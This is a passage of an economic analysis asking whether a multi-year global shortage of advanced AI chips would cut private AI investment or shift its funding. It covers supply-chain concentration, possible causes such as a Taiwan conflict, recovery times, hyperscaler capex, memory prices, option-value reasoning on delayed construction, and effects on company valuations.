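# Would a Long Shortage of AI Chips Shrink Private AI Investment or Shift Funding to Governments?

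## What is a hardware drought, and how much money depends on new chips?

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), together with the memory packaged with it. The AI chips that technology companies already have running in data centres make up the world's installed compute. *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (Subhani, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the computing capacity of all AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 every year since 2022. Private investors have paid for most of that growth and expect it to continue.

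A hardware drought is a period of two years or more in which few new advanced AI chips reach buyers anywhere. None has occurred. If one did, companies that had planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing power would find little to buy. Private investors might then take their money out of AI or wait for chips to become available again, or governments, whose AI budgets are so far much smaller, might replace them as funders.

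### How a chip reaches a data centre

The route has six stages (design, fabrication, memory, packaging, server assembly and installation), and no single company covers them all. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows a chip through these stages. Designers at Nvidia, its competitor AMD or a cloud company such as Google draw up the circuits with specialised software. Three suppliers provide about three-quarters of that software. Nvidia and AMD own no chip factories, so they send the finished design to a fabrication plant, or fab, which prints it layer by layer on silicon wafers. For advanced AI chips, that fab nearly always belongs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that use extreme-ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns.

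Memory is made separately. AI models need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so manufacturers stack several memory dies (small pieces cut from a wafer) into a block of high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only large producers. Packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, and TSMC dominates this step too, with a technique it calls CoWoS. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, many of them Taiwanese, build the packaged chips into servers and racks. At the data centre, the operator connects the racks to one another and to power and cooling. A lack of network switches or optical parts can delay a cluster at this stage even when the processors have arrived.

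Making a semiconductor can involve more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, so the loss of one input can stop output far downstream. Buyers can switch suppliers much more easily at some stages than at others. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the stages on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' market shares and reaches 10,000 when there is only one supplier. US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. AI models score about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, while high-bandwidth memory scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 (TSMC has about 90% of it), and extreme-ultraviolet machines close to 10,000. Akimitsu also gives Taiwan 92% of leading-edge logic fabrication, a widely quoted figure that *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) dates to 2019. Epoch AI's *What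 does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) still puts nearly all leading-edge fabrication and packaging with TSMC in Taiwan.

Chip production stays with its current manufacturers partly because competing with them takes so much money and skill. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) notes that a cutting-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and then needs engineers with rare know-how to raise its yield, the share of chips that work, to a profitable level. Few companies can afford to try, in logic chips or in memory. Switching manufacturers is also hard for customers. One manufacturer's logic chip is no direct substitute for another's, as CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* observes, and getting a design to work on a new manufacturing process takes years. According to *TSMC Risk*, from the technology newsletter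 Stratechery, Samsung and Intel need large orders to become credible rivals to TSMC, but the companies that could place those orders will not risk a product on an unproven fab.

### Depth, length and reach

A hardware drought is a fall in chip deliveries to a small fraction of their former level that lasts at least two years and affects buyers everywhere. Ordinary troubles in the chip market don't meet all three conditions. US export controls on China fail the last one because the rest of the world kept buying.

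Chip supply is growing throughout the 2026 shortage, so the market does not meet the depth condition for a hardware drought. *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that TSMC has told the American chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom that it cannot give them as much capacity as they want. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said early in the year that cloud companies had told him to ignore every other constraint because TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. In response, TSMC plans to raise its capital expenditure (capex), its spending on long-lived assets such as plants and machines, from $41 billion in 2025 to between $52 and $56 billion in 2026. Wei expects that money to produce almost no extra chips in 2026 and a significant increase only in 2028 and 2029. Stratechery argues that the shortage has already cost the largest technology companies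 revenue.

A fall in demand could also bring chip purchases close to zero, but chips would then pile up unsold and the rent for computing time would drop. In a drought, the owners of existing chips could charge more. Wei admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, because a fab's costs do not fall when its orders do.

Power and building permits are another, separate constraint. Akimitsu notes that a new generator in the United States now waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008. Late buildings already slow some purchases. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers of data-centre capacity were behind schedule. Such delays can limit installed compute just as a lack of chips can, but they have a different effect on what companies invest in. Companies have good reason to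 finance turbines and substations when power is scarce, but not when a chip shortage has left finished data halls empty, because another substation would then earn nothing.

### What could cause one

The most direct cause of a drought would be a war over Taiwan or a blockade of the island. A drought could start even if no missile hit the fabs. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists sabotage by Taiwan's government, TSMC's own employees or China, and adds that the risk of war alone could scare off investment in the island's plants. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds from the prediction market Manifold of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030, though its author thinks the 2027 figure may be a little high. Those odds don't include blockades. A war between the United States and China would also do damage far beyond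 AI. One estimate in Insurance Journal (2026) puts the first-year loss at 6.6% of US output.

An earthquake could do some of the same harm. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, economists found that losses spread from damaged firms to both their customers and their suppliers. But an earthquake would cause a drought only if it put many fabs or packaging lines out of operation for two years, rather than for weeks or months.

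Losing a key material stops production of the chips that need it, even if a higher price for the material would do almost no harm. Akimitsu explains that if an input accounts for a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ%. If a metal makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in the metal's price would therefore raise the chip's cost by less than 1%. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need in tiny amounts. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

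When only part of the supply of a chipmaking input is lost, the shortage tends to fall on other users. War closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, blocking around a third of the world's helium, which fabs use for cooling, and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas, which Taiwan and South Korea depend on for electricity. Epoch AI judged in April that AI chip production would probably continue. TSMC's electricity bill was less than 3% of its revenue in 2024, and chipmakers could outbid other buyers of helium. The analysis was cautious in one respect, as its author claimed no expertise in helium or war, but record data-centre spending in the following months is consistent with the forecast.

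Finally, export bans cause a worldwide drought only if they come from the places that make the chips or the machines used to make them. A Taiwanese or South Korean ban on chip shipments would reduce supply immediately. A Dutch ban on new ASML machines would take longer to have an effect, because installed machines can keep running as long as they get spare parts and servicing.

### How long recovery would take

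Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chip output range from less than two years to fifteen, partly because they measure different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 months, quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Time for other firms to catch up with TSMC | Rival fabs and their suppliers keep working |
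| Two to three years, from Wei, in Stratechery | Time to build one new fab | Peace, and normal access to machines and engineers |
| "Years", in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* | Time to move chip production to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad | No free capacity in those fabs, and designs that need reworking |
| Some 15 years, a 2022 claim quoted in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Time that world output would stay at the level of the early 2000s | Loss of Taiwan's fabs, its local suppliers and its engineers together |

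The 20-month figure is second-hand, and matching TSMC's manufacturing technique is easier than replacing its output. Switching to Samsung would not add any fabs, so Nvidia would first have to win capacity from Samsung's existing customers. Engineers would then have to adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's manufacturing rules, make new masks (the stencils for printing circuits) and work through months of poor yields.

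The 15-year claim is much more pessimistic. It assumes that even Samsung and Intel would run short of parts, because fabs in other countries also buy inputs from Taiwan, and that the knowledge of TSMC's engineers would take a generation to rebuild. Parts of this premise have weakened since 2022. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says that one of TSMC's six planned fabs in Arizona now operates, with high reported yields. World Trade Scanner's *Taiwan Chip Risk* cites a forecast by the industry association SEMI of $200 billion in spending on US chip plants through 2030, enough to raise the country's capacity by half. TrendForce's *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity* (2026) reports that packaging orders are spilling over from TSMC to other firms, including the American companies Amkor and Intel.

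Chipmaking outside Taiwan still has large gaps. TrendForce finds Samsung and Intel behind TSMC in the 3-nanometre generation of chips. Wafers made in Arizona go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, so the American fabs that make them would not help much in a blockade. If Taiwan's production were lost completely, several years therefore looks like a better guess than either extreme for how long the shortage would last. Building a single fab takes long enough to meet the two-year condition.

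### What a two-year freeze does to the stock

Fast growth makes the world's installed compute very young, and so very sensitive to an interruption. Take a stock of 1 unit at the end of one year. At Epoch AI's growth rate it reaches 3.3 units a year later, of which 2.3 are new. The share under a year old is

2.3 ÷ 3.3 ≈ 70%.

After two more years of normal growth, the stock of compute would be 3.3 × 3.3 ≈ 10.9 times as large. If deliveries stop for those two years, the stock stays at its current size, and the world has roughly one eleventh of the compute it expected. The table uses the same arithmetic to show how much a drought differs from a shortage. Today's stock is 1, and "last year's level" means computing capacity equal to what arrived in the year before the interruption.

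| Deliveries over two years | Stock after two years | Share of expected stock |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 3.3 times a year | 10.9 | 100% |
| Held at last year's level | 2.4 | 22% |
| A tenth of last year's level | 1.1 | 10% |
| None | 1.0 | 9% |

Flat chip deliveries would disappoint anyone who had planned for growth, but installed compute would still more than double. If deliveries fell to a tenth, losing the rest as well would make little difference.

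These figures measure computing capacity rather than the number of chips, because part of the growth comes from better designs. They also depend on the expected growth rate. If growth were expected to slow to a doubling each year, half the capacity would be under a year old after one year of that growth, and a two-year freeze would leave capacity at a quarter of the expected total.

The calculation assumes that no chips wear out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the life of an AI chip at typically only a few years. This makes little difference in a short drought. If every chip lasted exactly four years, a two-year freeze would remove only the 9% of the stock that was more than two years old when deliveries stopped, leaving about one twelfth of the expected compute instead of one eleventh.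 By the end of the third year, 30% of the original stock would be gone, and the remaining 70%, all installed in the last year before the freeze, would fail during the fourth. Real chips would not all fail at the same age, and owners often retire them because something better is on sale, a reason that would disappear in a drought. Still, a drought of four or five years could shrink the world's computing power, while a drought of one or two years would mostly stop it growing.

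### The money that waits for chips

Most of the spending comes from hyperscalers, the companies that own data centres on the largest scale, mainly Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up what these four companies have told investors they will spend in 2026. Amazon plans $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to $145 billion. The total is $720 to $740 billion, roughly 13 to 14 times what TSMC planned to invest in the same year. In the third quarter, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

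Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, also counts Oracle, a software company, and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and finds that the six companies together are spending at an annual rate of $1 trillion. Klein also finds that American business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells equalled 2.5% of US output in the third quarter of 2026, about double its average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024. The two figures do not cover exactly the same spending, because the companies' capex includes projects abroad and, in Amazon's case, the retail business, while the share of output covers all American businesses.

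Chips account for only part of these sums, though Carpinelli and colleagues call them the most costly item in an AI data centre. The rest of the spending still depends on chips, because a building with power and cooling earns nothing from AI without them. Much of the hardware is imported, and imports do not count towards domestic output, so if companies stopped buying foreign-made chips, US output would fall by less than their spending did.

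Investment could "deflate" in a drought in the sense that spending falls, or in the sense that boards and investors no longer want to put money into AI. Some fall in spending is close to certain, because companies cannot take delivery of chips that nobody makes. Willingness to invest need not fall with it, since a company may hold its cash for two years and place the same order as soon as a fab reopens.

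Valuations are a third matter, and they can move in the opposite direction from spending. In late October 2026 Alphabet reported capex of $51.4 billion for a single quarter. It had spent $9 billion more than its business brought in, and its shares fell by as much as 13%, as Subhani recounts. The company was buying more chips than ever at the time. A drought would put upward pressure on share prices, because existing chips would earn more as they became harder to replace, but also downward pressure, because investors would expect less growth.

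Smaller companies that rent out AI chips, known as neoclouds, often buy them with borrowed money, and their lenders expect payment on fixed dates. A neocloud with interest due and empty racks may last only a few months, while shareholders can wait for chip factories to recover.

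## What happens to company spending when there are few chips to buy?

A company's spending on chips equals the number it buys times the price of each. When supply tightens, the number falls and the price rises, so total spending on chips can rise or fall. A hypothetical company has a yearly capex budget of 100 and spends 60 on chips and 40 on buildings and power.

| Case | Chip volume | Chip price | Chip spending | Total, if building work continues |
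|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal supply | 100% | 1× | 60 | 100 |
| Shortage | 80% | 1.5× | 72 | 112 |
| Drought | 10% | 3× | 18 | 58 |

In the shortage, the company buys a fifth fewer chips at 1.5 times the price, so its chip spending rises from 60 to 72 (60 × 0.8 × 1.5). In the drought, it buys 90% fewer chips, so its chip spending falls to 18 even at triple the price (60 × 0.1 × 3). If it also halved its building work, its total spending would drop to 38.

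The 60–40 split is an illustration, but real budgets look similar. According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capex in the September quarter of 2026 on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and ordinary server processors.

Spending on chips stays level only if the price rises enough to offset the fall in volume. A 20% fall in volume requires a price 1.25 times as high, and a 90% fall requires a price ten times as high. The income a chip can earn limits its price. Suppose a chip normally earns back its price in two years and lasts four. It earns twice its normal price over its life, so no buyer would pay more than double unless rents rose. Rents would rise in a shortage, but they would have to rise fivefold to justify a tenfold price, and buyers who expected supply to recover soon would not count on rents staying that high. A deep shortage would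 therefore almost certainly reduce spending on chips.

### What dearer components did to budgets in 2026

In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) told investors to expect capex of roughly $190 billion for the calendar year, including about $25 billion (13%) from higher component prices. Price rises were a larger share of quarterly growth. Microsoft's spending rose by about $9 billion between the March and June quarters, and the company had forecast that higher component prices would add roughly $5 billion. The $25 billion estimate may have been too low, since memory prices kept rising for the rest of the year.

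The main type of memory is DRAM, the working memory of servers, computers and phones and the basis of high-bandwidth memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* gives figures from the research firm Counterpoint for the third quarter of 2026. Worldwide DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, at nearly $200 billion, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. The average price had therefore risen to

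4.69 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 4.5 times

its level of the year before. Some of that rise may reflect a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory.

DRAM contract prices also rose steeply. *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a notice on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网, reports increases of about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, with 20% forecast for the fourth. Together these would triple the price in nine months. The figures come from media reports that the research firm TrendForce passed on. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce itself forecasts a smaller fourth-quarter rise of 10 to 15% for conventional DRAM, and 15 to 20% for flash storage.

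Memory would still cost companies more in 2027 than in 2026, even if prices rose more slowly. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* reports that TrendForce expects price rises to slow to between 0 and 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027. At the midpoints of TrendForce's forecasts, the average price in 2027 would still be nearly 60% above the 2026 average, because most of the 2026 increase came after the year had begun.

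TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash storage take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capex in 2026 and will take up 68% in 2027, when total capex grows by half. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $53 is left for processors, networks, buildings and power. In 2027 they would spend $150 but have only $48 left for these, a fall of about 9% in a year of record capex.

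That forecast looks high. Microsoft puts about a quarter of its capex into long-lived assets such as buildings, so if memory took 68%, only about 7% would remain for processors and networks. But even if memory's share is lower, capex can mislead as a measure of AI growth, because a company can spend much more while installing little more equipment.

Memory makers first responded to high prices by shifting production from some customers to others. *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) found in June that the shortage had spread from high-bandwidth memory to almost every other kind. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reported in October that manufacturers were still shifting capacity towards servers, phone production was shrinking, and the supply of memory for personal computers looked likely to fall in 2027. In the September quarter,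 Microsoft's Azure revenue grew by 48%, while its revenue from Windows licences and devices fell by 22%, partly because of weak demand for computers.

AI companies would get less help from such shifts in a drought. If the world lost TSMC's output, taking memory away from phones would not replace the missing processors. Demand for high-bandwidth memory would probably collapse without processors to package it with, and its price might fall while processor prices soared. A ban on South Korean memory exports would do the opposite, leaving too little memory for the available processors. In either case, the price of the missing part would rise most, and total spending would fall because the other parts are useless without it.

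### Where the unspent money could go

In the drought example, chip spending falls from 60 to 18, which frees 42% of the original budget. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026, so the same share of their spending would be about $300 billion a year, more than five times TSMC's planned capex.

Some of this money would not become spare cash. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, notes that Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, had turned negative. A company in that position would first borrow less or stop drawing on its savings. Microsoft would have more cash to redirect. In the September quarter, its operations brought in $58 billion and it paid $39.4 billion for property and equipment, leaving $18.6 billion. If those payments fell in the same proportion as the total in the drought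 example, from 100 to 58, its free cash flow would nearly double to about $35 billion a quarter, provided that revenue held up.

| Use of the money | Possible result in a drought | Part of the company's capex? |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayments and loans to chipmakers | An earlier place in the queue, and more fabs later | No |
| Building a fab, alone or with a chipmaker | Chips after two to three years at best | Yes, if the company owns the plant itself |
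| Power plants | Electricity for future data centres, or for sale | Yes |
| Efficiency research | More work from installed chips | Mostly no, since wages are a running cost |
| Buying companies that own chips | More chips for the buyer, none for the world | No |
| Share buybacks, dividends or cash | No new computing power, though cash can buy chips later | No |

Several of these uses would keep money in AI even as reported capex fell, prepayments most directly. Chipmakers may not need the cash because, as Klein observes, most of the extra spending on AI already goes to a handful of suppliers such as Nvidia, TSMC and the three memory makers. They have more use for a customer who will bear the loss if a new plant sits idle. A customer can take on that risk by making a non-refundable prepayment or by signing a contract to pay whether or not it takes the chips.

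The 2026 shortage has already led AI companies to invest in things they used to rent. Klein quotes a stock-market filing by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which says the company is developing its own data centres, partly because available computing power is limited. Anthropic has also arranged for dedicated power generation. During a chip shortage, a power station would be a safer purchase than a data hall without chips, because its owner could sell the electricity to others.

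Efficiency research has the best record so far. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) said that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistants since the start of the year. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that customers quickly bought any capacity that such improvements freed. A chip shortage would make this work even more valuable. But the fourfold gain applies to one group of products, and engineers usually find the easy improvements first. Microsoft also nearly halved the time between a GPU's delivery and its first use, but that would not help if no GPUs were delivered. Efficiency research also could not absorb hundreds of billions of dollars, because it needs skilled engineers and computing time for experiments, which would both be scarce.

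An acquisition can get one company the chips it needs without adding to the world's supply. The previous owners then hold the cash and face the same shortage. Share buybacks and dividends take money out of the company. Microsoft paid its shareholders more than $43 billion this way in the year to June 2026, even while building as fast as it could, so it could pay out more without a new policy.

### Why chipmakers build slowly

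TSMC was slow to expand even when its customers wanted far more chips. According to Stratechery, TSMC raised its capital spending sharply in 2021, when the pandemic had caused chip shortages and the company expected strong demand from 5G phone networks. Spending then stayed roughly flat, falling in both 2023 and 2024, the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It rose by 37% in 2025, and the midpoint of the plan for 2026 adds another 32%. That money will add few chips before 2028, more than five years after ChatGPT's release. Construction accounts for two or three of those years, and most of the rest passed before TSMC decided to spend more.

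The caution made sense for TSMC, whose costs would not fall if orders fell. Overbuilding also leaves the industry with spare capacity, which can hold prices down for years. Wei said careless investment at the scale of the 2026 plan would be "a big disaster" for TSMC, and he spent three or four months checking demand with his customers and their customers. Stratechery argues that TSMC's restraint moves the risk to the hyperscalers, whose lost revenue is harder to see than an idle fab and will not bankrupt them.

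Stratechery proposes competition as the remedy, because TSMC would invest more if it feared losing customers to Samsung or Intel. If a shortage began with the loss of Taiwan's fabs, those two companies would get more orders than they could fill, but they would also have a new reason to hesitate before building. A fab that Intel started in the first year of a blockade would open in the third or fourth, and by then the blockade might be over and TSMC's plants running again, which would leave Intel with an expensive factory in a market that had too many.

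The hyperscalers' unspent money could remove much of that risk. With $300 billion a year, they could guarantee purchases from several new fabs for years after the drought, at tens of billions of dollars per fab. Recovery would still be slow, because ASML can make only so many machines and new workers need time to reach good yields. If the drought had also stopped ASML's production, money would help even less.

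### When it pays to leave a data centre unfinished

A company with a half-built data centre must decide whether to finish it without knowing when chips will come. *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, sets out the standard theory of such decisions. Dixit and Pindyck point out that when a company cannot recover its money, the future is uncertain and the project can wait, investing today gives up a valuable chance to learn more first. An ordinary calculation, which approves a project if its expected value is greater than its cost, leaves out the value of that chance.

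In their basic model the project's value V drifts up and down at random, and the cost of investing is I. The company should invest only when V reaches

V* = β ÷ (β − 1) × I,

where β is a number greater than 1, given by

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − ½]² + 2r/σ² ).

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value fluctuates in a year, and δ is the yearly cost of waiting as a share of the project's value. With r and δ both at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the company should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If σ doubles to 40%, the company should wait until the project is worth 3.7 times its cost. Greater uncertainty delays investment even if the average outlook stays the same.

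In a long shortage, the main uncertainty would be when chips would return. A small example shows its effect. Suppose that finishing a data hall costs another 40 and takes a year. Once chips arrive, the finished hall will be worth 60 after paying for them. Chips will return in either one year or five, with equal odds, and the company will learn which at the end of the first year. At 10% interest, the gains in today's money are as follows.

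| Decision | Chips return in one year | Chips return in five years | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish now | 14.5 | −2.7 | 5.9 |
| Wait a year, then choose when to finish | 13.2 | 9.9 | 11.6 |

Finishing the data hall now has a positive expected gain, so a company using the ordinary calculation would go ahead, but waiting is worth almost twice as much. If chips return early, a company that waited loses only a little by opening its hall a year late. If they return late, it has avoided paying for a hall that would have stood empty for years.

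This choice depends on the cost of finishing the building, not on the money already spent. If finishing the hall cost less than about 12, rather than 40, the company would do better to finish at once. In a shortage, companies would therefore tend to complete buildings that were nearly ready and stop work on those they had just begun. Construction spending would fall gradually as the nearly finished sites opened.

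Hyperscalers already plan for this kind of flexibility. When an analyst asked in July how Microsoft would cope with an AI glut, Hood said the company could slow its purchases of chips, its largest cost, and change the timing of much of its building work. In a chip shortage, Microsoft would have to buy fewer chips even if demand stayed high, and the timing of building work would be the main thing it could still control.

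Waiting is less attractive if the company would lose its place in a queue. A chipmaker with few chips to allocate may prefer customers whose data halls are ready, and a builder that gives up a grid connection may need years to get another. In the example, finishing now is better if a pause would cut the hall's value from 60 to less than about 52. Raising δ, the cost of waiting, has the same effect in the formula. If δ rises from 4% to 12% while σ stays at 20%, the project needs to be worth only 1.2 times its cost instead of twice. Dixit and Pindyck accept that a company may have to invest early to get ahead of a rival.

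Investors add to the pressure. CFO Dive quotes Dan Romanoff, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, as writing that investors doubt a company's future returns if it invests too much and its competitive position if it invests too little. A worldwide shortage would ease the worry about competitive position, because a company's rivals could not buy chips either. Companies would still compete for the first deliveries after the shortage, so they might stop construction while paying to keep their land, permits, power contracts and chip orders. This would cost far less than completing the buildings and would let companies restart quickly.

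The same theory applies to the few chips still on sale. A buyer who pays triple the usual price a month before supply returns has overpaid for a machine that loses value every year. Some companies would therefore refuse to buy chips at such high prices even though they wanted more computing power, and their spending would fall further than it would from the lack of supply alone.

### Would lower spending mean less willingness to invest?

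Microsoft's 2026 budget is a small example of how a company's spending can fall even when it still wants to invest as much. Its forecast for the year went from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. The first reduction came from an accounting change. Microsoft began to assume that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, which moved some leases into a category that does not count as capex. Its investment plans otherwise stayed the same.

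Microsoft's capex fell about $5 billion short of its forecast because outside data-centre capacity was delivered late. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*, reports capex of $45.2 billion in the September quarter, against a forecast of more than $50 billion. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that demand still exceeded supply. According to AlphaSense, Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027 as the delayed capacity arrives. Chen (2026), in *AI investment doubts rise, but chip demand keeps surging*, describes the same problem across the industry, with delays in buildings, power and permits that could postpone hundreds of billions of dollars of capex.

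Chip prices help distinguish a shortage from a loss of interest, since they would rise if supply were short and fall if there were too many chips for the demand. A company that prepaid for future chips and kept its building sites would still be investing in AI, whatever its current capital spending. But if it gave up those sites and paid the savings out to shareholders while chipmakers were still taking orders for later delivery, it would be less willing to invest than before.

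Companies could become less willing to spend as a shortage went on. In July 2026 Microsoft had $678 billion of contracted revenue yet to be recognized, with an average duration of 2.3 years. A two-year shortage would last almost as long as the average contract, and customers who did not receive the computing power they had ordered might not renew. Some commitments run much longer. Herrera reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing power by May 2033, which gives Microsoft a reason to resume buying chips even after a shortage of several years.

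If companies trusted that a chip shortage would end after two years, they would mostly postpone capital spending rather than cancel it. If nobody knew when chips would return, even a company that still believed in AI could rationally stop building, and for a time its accounts might look much like those of a company that had given up on AI. The longer the uncertainty lasted, the more of the money companies would put to other uses, and they might not move all of it back to AI when the fabs reopened.

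## What would AI companies be worth if their computing power stopped growing?

Investors value a company by its expected earnings, and they count distant earnings for less than near ones. A company that could buy no chips for three years would keep its present business, so a shortage would mainly threaten its growth value, the part of its market value that rests on expected growth. A shortage could also create scarcity rent, the extra income an owner earns because nobody can reproduce an asset quickly. The balance between these two effects would differ for companies that sell chips, own them or rent them.

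### A valuation with three flat years

Suppose that a company will earn 10 next year, that its earnings will then grow by 4% a year forever, and that it pays all of them out to shareholders. Investors discount future money at 8% a year, which means they would pay 100 today for 108 in a year's time. The company is worth

10 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04) = 250.

If its earnings never grew, it would be worth 10 ÷ 0.08 = 125, so half of its value is growth value.

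Now suppose a drought holds earnings at 10 for three years, then 4% growth resumes and the company earns 10.4 in the fourth year. The earnings from the three flat years are worth 25.8 today. At the end of the third year, the company will be worth 10.4 ÷ 0.04 = 260, which is worth 206.4 today. The total is about 232. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Case | Value today | Change |
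|---|---|---|
| Steady growth of 4% | 250 | |
| Three flat years, then a return to the old path in year four | 249 | less than −1% |
| Three flat years, with scarcity lifting earnings to 14 | 242 | −3% |
| Three flat years | 232 | −7% |
| No freeze, but long-run growth of 3% | 200 | −20% |
| No freeze, but a discount rate of 10% | 167 | −33% |
| Three flat years and a discount rate of 10% | 155 | −38% |
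| Growth never resumes | 125 | −50% |

Scarcity would have to raise earnings from 10 to about 17 in each of the three flat years to make up for the lost growth. But those flat years reduce the company's value much less than a small change in investors' long-run expectations would. Adding two percentage points to the discount rate, the return investors demand, cuts the company's value by a third even if chip supply is never interrupted. The effect of a shortage therefore depends heavily on its cause. A war over Taiwan would probably make investors demand a higher return on almost every risky asset, while an earthquake followed by a credible repair schedule might barely change the return they demand.

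The biggest omission in this example is a company that loses money while it waits. Suppose a second company will lose 10 in each of the next two years, earn 20 in the third and then increase its profits by 4% a year. At the same discount rate of 8%, it is worth about 411. If a shortage delays the first profit by three years and the losses continue, its value falls by 27% to about 300. The delay in profits accounts for four-fifths of the fall, and the extra losses account for the rest. The company also needs 50 in cash to reach its first profit, up from 20. If investors refuse to supply the extra 30, it will fail before it earns a profit and is worth only what a buyer would pay for its assets.

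### Companies that sell new chips

Chip designers have the most to lose because their income comes from new sales. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 93% of it from data centres. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the company then raised its forecast of revenue growth for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027, from 70% to about 75%. Investors who believed that forecast were valuing Nvidia on sales of chips that TSMC had not yet made.

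As a rough estimate from Nvidia's accounts, if its data-centre sales fell by 90% with prices and margins unchanged, they would bring in about $8 billion of gross profit a quarter, less than the $9.2 billion the company spends on research, staff and other operating expenses. If chip prices also tripled and production costs per chip stayed the same, operating income would be about $20 billion, compared with $77.5 billion in the October quarter. That assumes Nvidia could keep the whole price rise, but the owners of the last working fabs would be in a strong position to demand much of it.

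Nvidia has also promised to buy parts. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) puts these commitments at $390 billion, about ten months of revenue at the October pace. That is up from $279 billion a quarter earlier, an increase that 王 and 谭 (2026), in *直击英伟达财报电话会*, attribute mainly to multi-year memory purchases. If TSMC's fabs stopped, memory makers could keep delivering memory that Nvidia had no processors to pair with. What Nvidia owed would then depend on the contracts' terms for war or disaster. Nvidia has a large cushion, though, because it could stop returning cash to shareholders, who received $28.1 billion in that one quarter.

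The value of a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, would depend on whether its own plants were the ones that stopped producing. The loss of Taiwan's plants would destroy much of TSMC's business and make Samsung's and Intel's plants far more valuable. A ban on South Korean memory exports would leave TSMC's plants intact but short of orders, because its customers could not finish their AI chips.

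### What old chips earn when new ones are scarce

Rents for old AI chips rose in 2026, although they normally fall when better chips arrive. The most closely watched of these chips is the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38%, from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The firm surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against transactions. It also helps arrange rentals, which gives it good information but some financial interest in a busy market.

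In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in May, finance chief Colette Kress said that the price of renting an H100 had risen 20% since the start of the year, and that of the A100, a 2020 model, nearly 15%. Kress had a commercial reason to mention this, because customers can borrow more easily to buy chips that hold their value. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* cites Chinese industry sources who put the rise at 20 to 30% since October 2025 and thought that talk of 40% was exaggerated. One server with H200 chips, the H100's successor, cost 2.45 million yuan in February 2025 and was worth 3 million after more than a year of use.

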